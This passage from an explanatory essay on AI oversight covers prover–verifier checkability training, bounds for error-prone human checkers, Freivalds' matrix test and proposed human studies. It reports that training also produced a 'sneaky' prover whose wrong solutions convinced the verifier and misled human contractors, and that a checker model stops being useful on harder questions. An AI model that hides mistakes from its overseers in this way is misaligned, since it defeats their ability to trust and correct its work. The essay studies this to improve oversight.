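Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers first trained the model only to get the right answers. It became much more accurate, but the contractors became slower and less reliable at judging its solutions. The solutions had grown longer, often solving the same problem in several ways, which gives little protection against mistakes when the reader has only 45 seconds to check everything.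 Eventually the solutions became largely unintelligible.

The researchers then trained for *checkability*, using a small model as the verifier and a large one as the prover. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

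Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and far more of them were correct. The researchers were surprised that the prover had learned to write solutions people could follow, since no human readers took part in its training. The result suggests that a small model could be used to measure how difficult people find a solution, at least on simple mathematics.

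In a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, the contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. If the finding holds up, the training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model that is better at hiding mistakes from people.

Two other results depart from the theory of interactive proofs, in which the honest prover can be as powerful as it likes without becoming harder to check. First, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that the researchers call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model could avoid it by working out its answer first and then writing a separate proof for the reader. Second, training depended on the size of the gap between prover and verifier. It went well when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth.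 When the two models were the same size, the verifier didn't become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed these problems.

The method needs problems with known answers because its training has to reward correct answers. Zhang and colleagues mention later work by Amit and colleagues (2025) in which a model learns to prove its answers to a fixed checking program. Since a program checks the proofs, the work doesn't show whether people would find them easier to check.

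### A listener who makes mistakes

Completeness and soundness normally assume a verifier who carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption. In each round of their model,

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly,
- c is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly,
- a is the lowest probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer.

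In the worst case, every mistake lets a false claim through, so a false claim passes a round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). A true claim passes with probability at least ac. If these numbers stay the same and the person rejects the claim at the first failed check, then after n rounds

P(accept a false claim) ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ,

P(accept a true claim) ≥ (ac)ⁿ.

In the wine test, someone who is guessing passes a round half the time. Suppose the listener gets a round wrong 1 time in 20, for example by forgetting which wine they poured. Then q = 0.5, c = 0.95, and a = 1 if a real taster never makes a mistake. The bounds are as follows.

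| Rounds | Chance of accepting a bluffer, at most | Chance of accepting a real taster, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 0.00025% | 35.8% |

Each extra round makes it harder for a bluffer to pass but gives a real taster another chance to fail. With twenty rounds, the listener could reject a real taster up to 64 per cent of the time. To accept at most 5 per cent of bluffers and at least 90 per cent of real tasters, the listener needs at least five rounds, and with five must carry out each one correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

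Much of this problem comes from the rule that one failure ends the test. If the listener accepts anyone who gets at least 16 out of 20 right, a real taster passes at least 99.7 per cent of the time and a bluffer at most 1.1 per cent. A more forgiving rule works less well when a false claim would fail very few of the checks, because those failures look like the listener's own slips.

Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one large one. In their example, an AI claims that C is the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, A and B. A person checking this could multiply A by B and compare the result with C, or use a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. For the test, they choose a random vector t of 0s and 1s, work out Bt and then A(Bt), and compare the result with Ct. If C is wrong, A(Bt) and Ct differ with probability at least 1/2.

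A smaller case shows why. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the AI's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If t = (1, 1), then A(Bt) is (41, 93) but Ct is (41, 94), which reveals the error. If t = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), because the column with the error is multiplied by 0. Two of the four possible choices of t reveal the error.

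For the 20-by-20 tables, the person has the same total effort available either way. The targets are to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones.

| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Five random checks meet both targets, but full multiplication misses the first. Four checks would accept too many false claims, and six might reject too many true ones. These figures depend on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about how demanding each task is for a person, which they chose for illustration. If full multiplication is half as demanding as they assume, it also meets both targets.

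Small checks also do badly, as does debate, when a claim has many parts and a single bad part makes it false. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule that must satisfy 100 requirements. If the organiser checks one at random in each round and is right 90 per cent of the time, it takes 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent. Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

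The paper's simulations used only language models, one to answer difficult questions and another to challenge the answers. On 198 science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, 93.5 per cent of the answers that the checker accepted unchanged were right, compared with 51.1 per cent of the rest. On 513 harder questions, the same checker accepted 32 per cent of wrong first answers and only 25 per cent of right ones. A stronger pair of models still did well on the harder set. A checker can therefore stop being useful as the questions get harder, but the simulations can't show at what difficulty this happens for people. They also don't estimate c for a human reader, and the practical value of the paper's model depends on that number.

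### Predictions that need human overseers

Kirchner and colleagues' contractors came closest to overseeing an AI system, but they were checking school mathematics. Zhang and colleagues write that nobody has yet tested whether people can reliably carry out the checks in their model. They propose giving three groups the same claims, tools and total time. One group would check each claim as a whole, the second would check small pieces of evidence laid out in advance, and the third would ask an AI for each piece. Comparing the first two groups would measure how much splitting up the work helps, and comparing the last two would measure how much conversation helps.

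None of the experiments described here varied an argument's sensitivity to error. Researchers could test Li and colleagues' predictions with real judges by writing arguments that differ only in their margins, such as one with 50 supporting papers out of 99 and another with 66.

The predictions about lemmas and the order of lessons would be easier to test. Researchers could repeat Lage and colleagues' design with names that come up twenty times instead of twice, to find out when a definition starts to save time. To test the effect of order, they could teach two related rules to two groups in opposite orders and compare the total learning times, which plain description length predicts will be almost the same.

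The theorems about zero-knowledge proofs don't address whether an overseer would act on the evidence of the locked boxes as readily as on an explanation they could follow, so that question needs an experiment.

In all such studies, researchers can score an overseer's verdicts only when they know the right answers, so they have to use questions that someone else can already settle.
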